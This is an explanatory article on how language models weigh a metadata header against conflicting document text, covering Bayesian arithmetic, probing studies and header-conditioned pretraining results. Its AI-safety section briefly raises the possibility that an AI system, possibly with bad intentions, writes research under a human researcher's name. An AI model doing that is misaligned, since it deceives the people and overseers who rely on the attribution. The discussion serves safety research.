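# Which signal wins when a metadata header conflicts with document content

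## What is a metadata header, and how can it conflict with the text below it?

A metadata header is a short piece of text above a document that gives information about it, such as its source website, author, date, topic or quality. The content is everything below the header, including its style, quality and claims. Some developers add headers to the documents they use to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone writing a prompt can also type a header above a passage.

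Most of the time header and content agree. Suppose, though, that the line "en.wikipedia.org" stands above this forum post:

> ok for the LAST time the capitol of australia is SYDNEY not canbera, my cousin LIVES there, go read a book you clowns

A reader who saw only the header would expect calm, accurate prose, but without the header they would guess that the post came from a low-quality comment thread. A language model has to produce the next word given both the header and the post.

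### From next-word prediction to headers

A language model learns by predicting real text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes the tokens so far, its context, and gives every possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text x:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The program generates text by drawing a token from the distribution, adding it to the context and repeating. After the question "What is the capital of Australia?" a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability and gives lower probabilities to Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

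Whatever already stands in the context shifts the probabilities of what follows. Statisticians call this conditioning. A header c joins the context at the front:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

A language model predicts each word from the header and all the words before it, so the header can in principle affect the last word of a document as much as the first. But the preceding text grows as the document goes on, while the header stays one line long. The usual architecture doesn't mark the header's tokens as more authoritative than the rest, so the model learns how much weight to give them from its training text.

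The usual historical reference point is a model from the software company Salesforce. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, with a "control code" in front of every sequence. They took each code from the text's source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, one of 45 Reddit forums, Amazon reviews with their star ratings, or the web address of a news page, rather than from a judgment of the text itself. The model then continued the same opening words differently depending on the code. "A knife" under the code Horror continued as a scene with a scream and a spider, and under Reviews as "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well."

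Web addresses gave finer control. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN link about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year in it. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the year was 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was 2014, and Trump and May when it was 2018. (Gordon Brown had replaced Blair three months before the 2007 date, so the model got the period right but the prime minister wrong.) The model had learned how addresses relate to articles, and it applied that pattern even though none of these links led to a real page.

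*CTRL* was not strictly first. It cites earlier work that used domain and language tags, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had introduced Grover a few months before it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover generates news articles and takes the website, date, authors and headline as separate fields. It can also write a byline for a finished article.

A metadata header is useful because a model blends together texts whose origins it isn't given. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sentences that place the basketball player LeBron James at the Cavaliers and others that place him at the Lakers. Each was true in its year, but a model that isn't given the year averages over them and ends up with low confidence in either.

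Headers now come in many forms:

- A web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line above a document.
- An author, as in Grover's byline field, which sits between the date and the headline.
- A date. Dhingra and colleagues used the plain prefix "year: 2014".
- A quality score. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, took an automatic rating of a page's educational value and wrote it either as a single digit from 3 to 5 or, more finely, as a number between 25 and 50.
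- A topic, such as the code Legal in *CTRL*.
- A speaker tag, such as "AI:" at the start of a line, after which a model produces what an AI system would plausibly say.
- Plain attribution in a prompt, for instance the words "ARC Technical Report" before a title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group.

Developers also combine several kinds of metadata in one header. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) puts a web address, a country and a continent above each news article. The practice extends beyond small research models. The 196-billion-parameter model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was trained on documents with a readable line giving content type, language, domain and source. Training on documents with headers is called metadata conditioning. A chat model without this training can still read a header in a prompt, where it acts as a source label, another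 statement that may or may not be true.

### Three kinds of conflict

A header conflicts with the text below it when that text would be much more likely under a different header. Conflict is therefore a matter of degree. The rant about Sydney could have come from en.wikipedia.org, since an editor might lose their temper on a talk page or an article on internet trolls might quote it, but such rants are far more common on forums.

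A conflict matters only if the text carries its own evidence of where it came from, and it carries plenty. Fan and colleagues moved the quality score from the top of the document to the bottom, so that their model had to predict it from the text, and its predictions of the two-digit score became highly accurate. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that current models can identify an author, human or AI, from a single text. Keskar and colleagues had already made a crude version of this inference in *CTRL*, where they asked which control code made a given sentence most probable, with every code equally likely beforehand. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were the Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science, in that order. But a model's reading of this evidence can depend on punctuation. Without the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out of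 the top three and a forum for simple explanations came first.

The Sydney post conflicts with its header in three ways at once, so an experiment has to test each conflict separately to be informative.

The capitals and insults conflict with the header in style. Correcting the spelling and the city would leave only this conflict, because "It is CANBERRA, you clowns" is true but does not sound like an encyclopedia.

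A conflict of quality concerns how well the text is written and supported. The post misspells "capital" and cites a cousin as evidence, and a polite paragraph could have the same faults.

Factual claims can conflict even when the text has no visible flaw. For example, a well-written, Wikipedia-style paragraph might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model can detect the conflict only from its prior knowledge, meaning the answer it would give without the passage.

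That third signal makes factual conflicts harder to interpret than the others. A model that reads the paragraph and still answers "Canberra" isn't necessarily following the header, because it would have given that answer with no header at all. The header's own effect is also unclear. The name Wikipedia suggests that whatever comes next should be accurate, which favours Canberra, but it also lends authority to the sentence directly below it, which favours Sydney. Style conflicts don't have this ambiguity, because the header favours neutral prose and the content favours more shouting.

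*CTRL* includes one case that comes close to a conflict. Keskar and colleagues put the control code for Reddit's politics forum above a prompt that began in French, a pairing absent from their training data. The model continued in French, wrote about American immigration policy, and added a Reddit link. The output followed the code in topic and the prompt in language. But this is only one sample, and a text's language and topic are mostly independent, so we can learn little from it about what happens when both signals affect the same choice.

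### Three ways to measure which signal wins

When a header and the content imply different things, the header "wins" if the model's output matches what the header implies. But a model can produce several kinds of output, and some may match the header while others match the content.

The most direct test is to give a model the Wikipedia line followed by the Sydney post and see whether it continues with encyclopedic prose or another angry reply. Researchers can score this automatically. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from their models, with and without en.wikipedia.org in front, and ran a toxicity classifier over them. They put no hostile post below the header, so their test shows whether a header steers the output, but not whether it still does so when the text below conflicts with it.

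A second measure is how the model answers a question placed after the same header and post, such as what the capital of Australia is. Mukherjee and colleagues built a strict version of this test for geography, with 1,700 questions, such as which agency publishes the census, whose correct answer depends on which of two countries the header names. Each question formed a pair with its two headers, and a pair counted only if the model's scores moved toward the right answer under both. Their three-billion-parameter model, pretrained with headers, succeeded on 24% of pairs. Testing accuracy under a single header would have missed this problem, since a model that always gives the American answer is right whenever the header reads United States. Here too, no passage contradicted the header, which competed only with the model's default answer.

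The last measure uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read properties of the text from these activations. Fan and colleagues trained probes for topic, quality and authorship. For authorship, they used 2,157 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers and gave the model at most the first hundred tokens of each. Probes on the later layers identified the writer with 100% accuracy on articles held back for testing. In the running example, a probe could show whether the activations after the rant resemble those after a Wikipedia article or those after a forum post.

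A probe of a model's activations and the model's own answer can disagree. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on German texts by people and by AI systems: chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The models contained information that separated the two groups, but their answers did not reflect it when they were asked directly who had written a text. Several rated the AI texts as more likely to be human-written than the human texts. The paper connects this to post-training, the later stage that turns a raw predictor into an assistant. The result is slightly at odds with the finding that frontier models can identify an author from one text, though 25 words of German chat is not much to go on. When a header conflicts with the text, a model may answer as if the header were true while its activations reflect the forum the text came from, and an experiment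 that records only the answer would miss that.

### Why AI safety researchers care

The question became pressing through a proposal for using powerful models safely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a language model might be a pure predictor, with no goals of its own, that estimates what text would appear in the world given what it has seen so far. People could then get useful work from the model by choosing the conditions well. The paper's recurring example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Someone would condition the model on a document by capable human researchers and use the text it predicts.

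Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this on GPT-3.5. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. With "ARC Technical Report" added before the title, it wrote a report that was presented as a solution. The attribution clearly changed the continuation, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether it brought out the model's best attempt or just the sort of claim expected in such a report.

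Words in a prompt are weak evidence of a document's source, since anybody can type "New York Times" above anything. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore mark every training document with its true date and web address, so that a user could later condition on an article actually appearing at nytimes.com. They want developers to commit publicly to keeping this metadata as genuine as possible during training. False metadata would be fine in use, and some of the plan requires it, because a research forum post dated years ahead does not exist yet. The plan therefore relies on a model following an untrue header. They concede that metadata is only an observation, which somebody could fake or mislabel, and that a model may keep some doubt about it.

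The content can add to that doubt. A superb chess game from 1990 almost certainly had human players, while one from 2022 almost certainly involved a computer. Similarly, the better the research a user asks for, the more likely its author is an AI system, possibly one with bad intentions, whatever name the header gives. Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this when they had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI and then prompted it for the byline, which it completed with "an AI writer". When they asked for the byline before the article, it gave the name Sophia. The model had been fine-tuned as an assistant, which may have biased it toward naming an AI, so the example is suggestive at best.

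A newer design uses source labels for a different purpose, to separate what someone claimed from what is true. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a predictor that estimates whether statements are true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues distinguish "Newton has an apple" from "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The second can be true even if Newton had no apple. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore presents most ordinary sources in the training data as claims, labeled with author, venue and time, and leaves the model to infer whether they are true. Even if the data includes a million pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the model should learn from them only about the people who write such pages.

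Hubinger and colleagues need the label to shape what the model writes, whereas LawZero needs it to keep the model from treating a claim as fact. A wrong label does damage in both cases. If the Sydney post were labeled en.wikipedia.org, LawZero's predictor would wrongly learn that Wikipedia had published it, unless the capitals and the mention of a cousin led it to discount the label.

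## What would an ideal predictor conclude from a contradictory header?

An ideal predictor uses the rules of probability to combine information about how common each kind of document is, what text each kind contains, and how often its header is wrong. No real model is an ideal predictor, but researchers can calculate exactly how much text it should take to outweigh a header and compare real models with that figure.

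### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the Sydney post under "en.wikipedia.org" can only be one of two things, an ordinary Wikipedia article (A) or a forum post (B). The predictor sees the header c and the text x but not the source, so the source is latent and the predictor has to infer it. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a source is proportional to how common that source is, times how often it comes with this header, times how probable it makes this text. Dividing the product for A by the product for B gives the odds between them, and taking the natural logarithm turns the multiplication into a sum:

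ln [P(A | c, x) / P(B | c, x)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + ln [P(c | A) / P(c | B)] + Σᵢ ln [p(xᵢ | A, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / p(xᵢ | B, x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]

A positive total favours the article and a negative one favours the forum. The formula assumes that the header gives no information about the text beyond its source. The header contributes one term, fixed before the text begins, while every new token adds another. If the text keeps looking more like a forum post than an article, its terms will eventually outweigh any finite header term.

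Suppose articles and forum posts are equally common, so the first term is zero. Suppose also that 99% of Wikipedia articles carry the Wikipedia line, and 1% of forum posts carry it by mistake. The header then multiplies the odds of an article by 99, which adds ln 99 = 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) to the log odds. If each token of the text is about 5% more likely in a forum post than in an article, it subtracts about 0.05 nats. The text cancels out the header after about 92 tokens, or roughly 70 words.

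If only one header in 10,000 is wrong, the header provides 9.2 nats of evidence, and the text needs about 184 tokens to outweigh it. Making headers a hundred times more reliable therefore only doubles the amount of text needed.

| Tokens of forum-like text | P(Wikipedia article), headers 99% right | P(Wikipedia article), headers 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 89% | 99.9% |
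| 100 | 40% | 98.5% |
| 150 | 5% | 85% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 250 | 0.04% | 4% |

The predictor averages the two sources' next-word distributions, weighted by these probabilities. Near the crossover, it gives some probability to a calm next word and some to an insult. Whichever word it draws counts as further evidence, so a generated continuation soon tips toward one source rather than becoming half-angry encyclopedia prose.

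In real text, evidence is spread much less evenly than 0.05 nats per token. Most words in the Sydney post are about as common in articles as on forums, but "you clowns" is more common on forums. Two phrases that are each ten times as common on forums together provide 4.6 nats of evidence, enough to cancel the 99% header. If forum posts also outnumber articles ten to one, that prior offsets 2.3 nats of the header's evidence, and only 46 tokens at 0.05 nats each are needed to cancel the rest.

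The example also treats tokens as independent, and they aren't. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the exact sum, in which each token's term depends on all the tokens before it. Once somebody has typed one word in capitals, a second is less surprising whatever the source, so it should count for less. Multiplying the ratios over-counts such evidence, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes of forecasting systems that read a series of related news items. It corrects for this by multiplying every term by a constant factor below one. With a factor of one half, the 92 tokens would become 184.

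A single error rate is too coarse as well, because what counts is how often headers are wrong in this particular way. Suppose 1% of forum posts carry a wrong address, but the wrong addresses scatter evenly over 1,000 sites. Then only one forum post in 100,000 carries Wikipedia's, the header is worth 11.5 nats, and the text needs 230 tokens. If a bug stamps "en.wikipedia.org" on every mislabeled page, the figure is 92 again. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive the general version for a tool or person that hands a model an answer. For a source that is right with probability r, the ideal shift toward its answer is ln [r / (1 − r)] minus the logarithm of the probability of that particular error. (Real models depart from this, partly by giving too little weight to what they already favoured.)

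### When no header was ever wrong

A developer who copies each web address from the crawl that fetched the page may have no wrong headers. If so, P(c | B) is zero. If Wikipedia articles contain rants like this one even very rarely, the header's term is infinite and no amount of text can outweigh it. The predictor then concludes that it is reading a very strange article. But if no article in the training data read like this, the combination of header and text has probability zero under both sources, so the odds are zero divided by zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

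A real network still produces a prediction, because its output layer gives every token some probability. But its training data did not include this combination of header and content, so training never corrected its response to it, and the prediction depends on how the network generalises.

A sensible learner never concludes that errors are impossible. By Laplace's rule, a learner who began with no view of the error rate and has seen n correct headers and no wrong one should put the chance that the next header is wrong at 1 in n + 2. After a million correct headers, that makes the header worth 13.8 nats, or 276 tokens in the running example. This figure depends largely on the learner's starting assumptions, which nobody chose for a neural network.

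Two experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, suggest that such models could either generalise or fail to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trained models on artificial documents from five hidden "concepts", each a set of rules for which token tends to follow which. The models could work out from examples in a prompt which of the five concepts it came from, but they failed when prompts came from five new concepts. The paper's theory excludes this case by assumption, along with prompts of probability zero.

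Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, got a different result when they varied the number of training tasks. Each task was a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict outputs from up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 rules in training, the model behaved like an ideal Bayesian that assumes only those rules exist, and it did badly on new ones. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more training on the same rules made the model better at rules it had never seen, even though the training objective favoured treating the training rules as the only ones.

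If headers work similarly, a model that saw thousands of sites and every sort of text might handle a new pairing of header and content sensibly, while a model that saw only a few dozen sites might not. This is a guess by analogy with regression, which has no headers. Pretraining experiments on artificial grammars with accurate headers address the question more directly.

### Explanations that keep both signals

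The two-source example forces a choice between a true header with an article below it and a false header with a forum post below it. An ideal predictor would consider other sources as well, and several of them make both the header and the rant unsurprising. They lead to different next lines:

| What the document is | What probably comes next |
|---|---|
| An article that quotes the rant | A closing quotation mark, a citation and a neutral comment |
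| A vandalised article | More abuse for a line or two, then ordinary prose about Canberra |
| An argument on a Wikipedia talk page | The writer's signature, then another editor asking for civility |
| A parody of Wikipedia | A numbered footnote citing the cousin |
| A forum post with the wrong header | Another angry reply |
| An impostor's page | More arguments for Sydney, made to look well sourced |

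An impostor is a poor explanation for this post, since anyone borrowing Wikipedia's name would presumably write more like Wikipedia. It is a much better explanation for the well-written paragraph that gives Sydney as the capital. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a case of the same kind, in which an AI system writes under a human researcher's name.

Any further explanation is added to the sum in the same way as the first two. Suppose one Wikipedia article in 1,000 is vandalised, and vandals write just like angry forum users. Vandalism starts 6.9 nats behind the ordinary article and overtakes it after 138 tokens. Whether vandalism is likelier than a mislabeled forum post depends on how often headers are wrong. The mislabeled post is about ten times likelier if 1% of forum posts carry the Wikipedia line, but vandalism is about ten times likelier if only one in 10,000 does. More abuse of the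 same kind can't reverse either result, because both explanations predict it equally well.

If headers are very reliable, a long stretch of contradictory text should lead the predictor to conclude that the document is an odd one from the stated source, rather than that the header is false. It would then expect another insult in the next sentence but encyclopedia prose by the end of the page. An experimenter would therefore find that the content wins when scoring only the next sentence, but might find that the header wins when scoring the whole page.

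### Do language models update like this?

The theoretical case for expecting language models to do something like this comes mainly from Xie and colleagues. They assume that a writer picks a hidden concept and then produces the whole document from it. To predict such documents perfectly, a model has to infer the concept as it reads, which is the calculation above with "concept" in place of "source".

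Xie and colleagues' harder result concerns prompts that are improbable under the training data. A list such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" jumps from person to person in a way that biographies do not. They prove that the model still finds the right concept as examples accumulate, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. A header above the wrong text is also an unnatural join, so the result is encouraging, but it covers an idealised kind of document. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

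Trained networks can at least do the Bayesian calculation. Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks in which the exact Bayesian answer is known and memorising is impossible. Small transformers matched that answer to within a thousandth of a bit, while simpler networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger.

For models trained on real text, the best support is an experiment on personas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 questions, answered as, say, a psychopath would answer them. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next one in character. They also steered the models by adding a fixed vector to their activations. Their formula for the log-odds of the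 persona is

ln odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, b is the model's starting inclination, N is the number of examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Like a header in the ideal calculation, steering shifts the total by a fixed amount, and the examples keep adding to it. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with its behaviour at 0.98. It also predicted well how many examples would tip the model into the persona (a correlation of 0.97).

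The models depart from the ideal in the exponent. These examples all point the same way, so by the simple count their evidence should grow in proportion to N, but it grew more slowly. Slower growth would make a header harder to overturn. With proportional growth, a header worth twice as many nats takes twice as much text to overturn. If evidence grew with the square root of length, it would take four times as much. The fit has limits because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts and considered only two alternatives at a time, and because a steering vector differs from a line of text.

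A statement above a series of coin flips looks more like a header. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models what share of flips land on heads and asked for the next flip. Models without chat training gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, almost regardless of the stated share. Chat versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated share was 0 or 100%. Putting actual flips in the prompt worked better than stating the share. Three flips helped noticeably, but even a hundred did not bring the models all the way to the true rate.

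It would be hasty to conclude that headers are weak, because nothing in ordinary pretraining ties a sentence about a coin to the flips below it the way *CTRL*'s codes were tied to their documents. The more useful finding for headers is that models discount old evidence. Gupta and colleagues gave models 100 flips whose rate changed halfway, and the models' estimates fit a Bayesian who gives old flips less weight. The discount varied widely, but even the model that discounted least multiplied the weight of earlier flips by 0.91 at each step, so all the flips it had seen never carried more weight than about 11 new ones. If a model treated prose like this, the evidence from the text would stop growing, but the header would fade too, since it is the oldest evidence in the context.

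The best-known objection is that models are not Bayesian at all. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, start from data whose order carries no information, such as the patients in a drug trial. If a Bayesian imagines some missing patients before predicting the next one, the imagined patients should not change the prediction on average, because they contain no new facts. Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama-2 to GPT-4 on coin flips, bell-curve data and a toy diagnosis task. After 50 real flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but they drifted more often when they generated 100. Several failed on the other tasks even over short runs. The paper concludes that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

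Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that sensitivity to order measurably increases prediction error and is a matter of degree. In their tests, model predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the data, most clearly when there was little data. The objection is also somewhat weaker for headers, because sentence order in a document carries information and a perfect Bayesian reader would be sensitive to it. Still, the objection shows that the 92-token figure is not a forecast for any actual model.

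Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, come closest to testing a wrong header. They gave models an estimate of a coin's chance of heads from a source with a record of 95% or 55% accuracy, then showed 16 new flips. Their ideal observer assumes that the source's estimate is either right or uninformative. Suppose a 95% reliable source reports a 75% chance of heads, but only 4 of the 16 flips are heads. By their formula, the probability that the source is right falls from 95% to about 1%, and the predicted chance of heads on the next flip falls from 74% to 28%. The observer should therefore discount an unreliable source from the start and drop any source once the evidence contradicts it.

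Of the six models that Li and colleagues tested this way, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source and dropped it. Across flips that agreed and disagreed with the report, it kept 83% of the reliable source's influence and 45% of the unreliable one's. Gemma-3-12B discounted the unreliable source but did not drop it, Qwen3-8B dropped it without discounting it, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Llama's answer also depended on the wording of the question. It kept the source's figure when asked how many of the next 100 flips would be heads, but revised it when asked for the probability of heads on the next flip.

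Layout affected how much weight the models gave the evidence, but it would not affect an ideal observer. Three models gave 16 flips too much weight when the flips started a new line after a record of 64. When the same flips continued the record's line, two of the three models almost ignored them. A line break or blank line under a header could plausibly matter in the same way.

Larger models were not reliably better. Nine models of up to 397 billion parameters gave a written-out list of 64 flips the weight of 20 to 53 new flips, and a one-line summary of the same flips the weight of 9 to 151. Three of the models came close to the correct 64 with either form, at 58 to 67, when they reasoned in writing and put the counts into the context before answering. A model that reasons about whether a header is wrong might therefore weigh it quite differently from one that only continues the text.

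## What does pretraining with accurate headers teach a model to rely on?

Training rewards a model for using a header whenever the header improves its predictions of the text below. If every header is accurate, the model never sees a case where it should have relied on the text instead. The training runs in this section used real web addresses, or labels that researchers computed from the documents themselves. They show how much a model comes to depend on headers and which skills it learns less well as a result. But no document carried another source's header, so these runs cannot show which signal a model would follow when header and text conflict.

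### Headers for 90% of training, then none

In MeCo (Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown), Gao and colleagues add headers in three steps:

1. They cut each web address down to its domain name, so that "en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates" becomes "en.wikipedia.org", and put it above the document.
2. For the first 90% of training, the model sees the header but learns only from its errors on the document's tokens. In preliminary runs, learning to predict the header as well slightly lowered test scores.
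3. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on new documents without headers, so that it also works for people who don't supply one.

*Step 3.5 Flash* handles the second step differently. It first trains the model to predict the header tokens too. It drops those tokens from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only later, when the model is expected to know how to use headers.

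Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of text with headers, then tested it without headers on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without headers. Training without headers took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so headers reduced the data needed by 33%. Headers raised scores by 0.2 to 1.0 points for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and by 0.8 and 1.1 points when models were trained on two other collections of web text.

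A one-point difference is small for a comparison of single training runs. The researchers repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of documents, and the average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, but this leaves out any variation from the first nine tenths. The header-trained model did better on exam questions but no better at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between, was 13.3, against 13.2 for the ordinary model.

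The cooldown was essential, because a model that saw headers until the end of training averaged 50.3%, more than five points below ordinary training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the score fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8% to 37.2%. But the score on a test of physical common sense fell only 1.4 points, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose by almost six.

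A short cooldown on header-free documents lifted the scores above the baseline, so the model had probably kept its knowledge but lost the ability to use it without a header. A cooldown of 20% worked as well as one of 10%, and 30% did slightly worse. Mixing the header-free documents in from the start, instead of saving them for the end, gave 56.4%.

A header-trained model scored nearly 28 points lower on one benchmark when the header was missing, which is about the mildest departure from its training. A wrong header is a different kind of departure, and MeCo's results don't show whether it would do more or less harm.

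### A random string works as well as an address

A header can help a model even when the address in it is meaningless, as long as pages from the same site share it. Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", that stayed the same for all pages from one site. The average was 56.7%, the same as with real domain names.

Other variants fit this explanation. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", made the groups much larger and lowered the average to 56.2%. The most frequent 2% of domains cover 65% of the documents, but keeping only those and marking all others "unknown" gave 56.3%, so the rare sites contribute too. Short topic labels from another language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that grouping may help because the model learns which groups are worth learning most from, or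 because it organises what it learns by group, but they leave the question open.

If headers only group similar documents, a header means something like "a text similar to the others that had this string above them". The Sydney post would then conflict with its header because it reads unlike other Wikipedia pages, not because the model associates Wikipedia with trustworthiness. But the random strings passed a benchmark test that had no header in the prompt. When used as headers in a prompt, they might shape a continuation less strongly than a real address, whose words also occur in ordinary text.

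A later result suggests that grouping doesn't fully explain the benefit of headers. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues put the same five blank tokens above the documents. Identical tokens cannot group documents, yet the model averaged 47.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training and 47.7% for full web addresses. Some of the benefit therefore didn't depend on information in the header. In its last layer, this model attended much less to the fourth blank token when processing high-quality documents, so it had apparently learned to distinguish documents by quality without a label.

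### How much does a trained model miss its header?

Mukherjee and colleagues measured dependence on headers by testing two models of about a billion parameters on the same news articles, with and without headers. The model trained with headers had a perplexity of 9.33 when the articles had headers and 10.45 when they didn't, an increase of 12%. The perplexity of the model trained without headers rose by only 1%, from 9.85 with them to 9.97 without. So the model trained with headers had the lowest perplexity when headers were present and the highest when they were absent, although the error ranges for the two results without headers overlap.

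Reliance on headers looks much weaker in the models' answers. In the geography test, the three-billion-parameter model trained with headers succeeded on 24% of pairs, while a model of the same size trained without them succeeded on 21% when it got the same header in its prompt. At one billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% with header training and 6.0% without. Most of the ability to use a location header therefore came from model size and from reading the header like any other text in the prompt, and header training added less than three points.

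Headers also did not replace missing knowledge. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of training, the model predicted that continent's articles worse, with or without accurate headers above them.

### Learning to use a source without learning to recognise it

Without a header, a model has to infer the source from the text and average over the possibilities, as the ideal predictor does. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this out for a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. With f for the source,

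p(next token | text so far) = Σ_f p(next token | text so far, f) · p(f | text so far)

The first factor is how a text from each source would continue, and the second is how likely each source is, given the text. If the developer supplies f, the model doesn't need the second factor and only has to predict how a text from that source would continue.

When an accurate header gives the source, the model also gets no practice at inferring the source from the text. It improves at that inference only if a better guess would reduce its error, and a better guess doesn't help when the header already gives the answer. The model still uses the text to track what the article is about and what it has already said, but training doesn't reward it for detecting whether the text reads like Wikipedia.

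Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse without this practice in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used artificial languages, so the source of every text is known exactly. Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, and the symbols after the last round are the text. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and each text uses one of them. The five choices define the text's grammar, so there are 2⁵ = 32 grammars. In the paper's smaller illustration, with two rounds, one pair of choices can produce only the strings 0001, 00101, 11101 and 111101.

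Higuchi and colleagues trained four versions of a 12-layer model. One had no headers, and the other three had headers listing the first choice, the first three or all five. For these three, they blanked out the header on about half of the training texts, so the models had far more practice without headers than MeCo's 10% cooldown provides.

Without headers at test time, all four versions had nearly identical loss, so training with headers seemed harmless by this measure. With headers, the header-trained versions did much better.

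The models differed when Higuchi and colleagues trained probes to read the five choices from the models' activations. After only five tokens of text, probes on the models trained with three or five choices did no better than chance, while probes on the model without header training did clearly better. Practice with labels had made the models worse at recognising what the labels describe, though the gap had mostly disappeared by 50 or 100 tokens.

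The same pattern appeared when the models had to complete a text from its first few tokens. The table gives the share of completions that were grammatical.

| Choices in the training header | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| First one | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| First three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
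| All five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

The model trained with full headers never produced a grammatical text when given five tokens of context. With 25 to 50 tokens it caught up, and the two models trained with partial headers did slightly better than the one trained without headers.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same split as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example, but for a whole completion y, a prompt x and a header j:

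p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, j) p(j | x) dj

With 32 possible headers, the integral is a sum. Training with headers improves the first factor, predicting text given the grammar, because the model can learn each grammar separately. But it makes the model worse at the second factor, inferring the grammar from the prompt. This weakness does no harm when a long prompt leaves little doubt about the grammar, so the model benefits from its better predictions, but it causes the model to fail when a short prompt leaves a lot of doubt.

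This account fits the probes and the completions, but the loss less well. A model that can't identify the grammar after five tokens ought to predict the next token worse, yet the losses at that position were 0.8867 without header training and 0.8866 with full headers. The paper suggests that the gain in one factor offsets the loss in the other. That could explain the equal averages, but it hardly explains why one model then fails every completion. The grammar check also accepts any text that follows the pooled rules of all 32 grammars, so a model could switch grammars halfway and still pass. The check therefore doesn't measure how closely a model keeps to the source that the prompt implies.

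Probes on real text suggest the opposite. Fan and colleagues ran their 100-token probes for authorship, topic and quality on several of the models in *Beyond URLs*, leaving the header empty. The model trained without metadata did worst on all three. Training with full web addresses helped most with authorship and quality.

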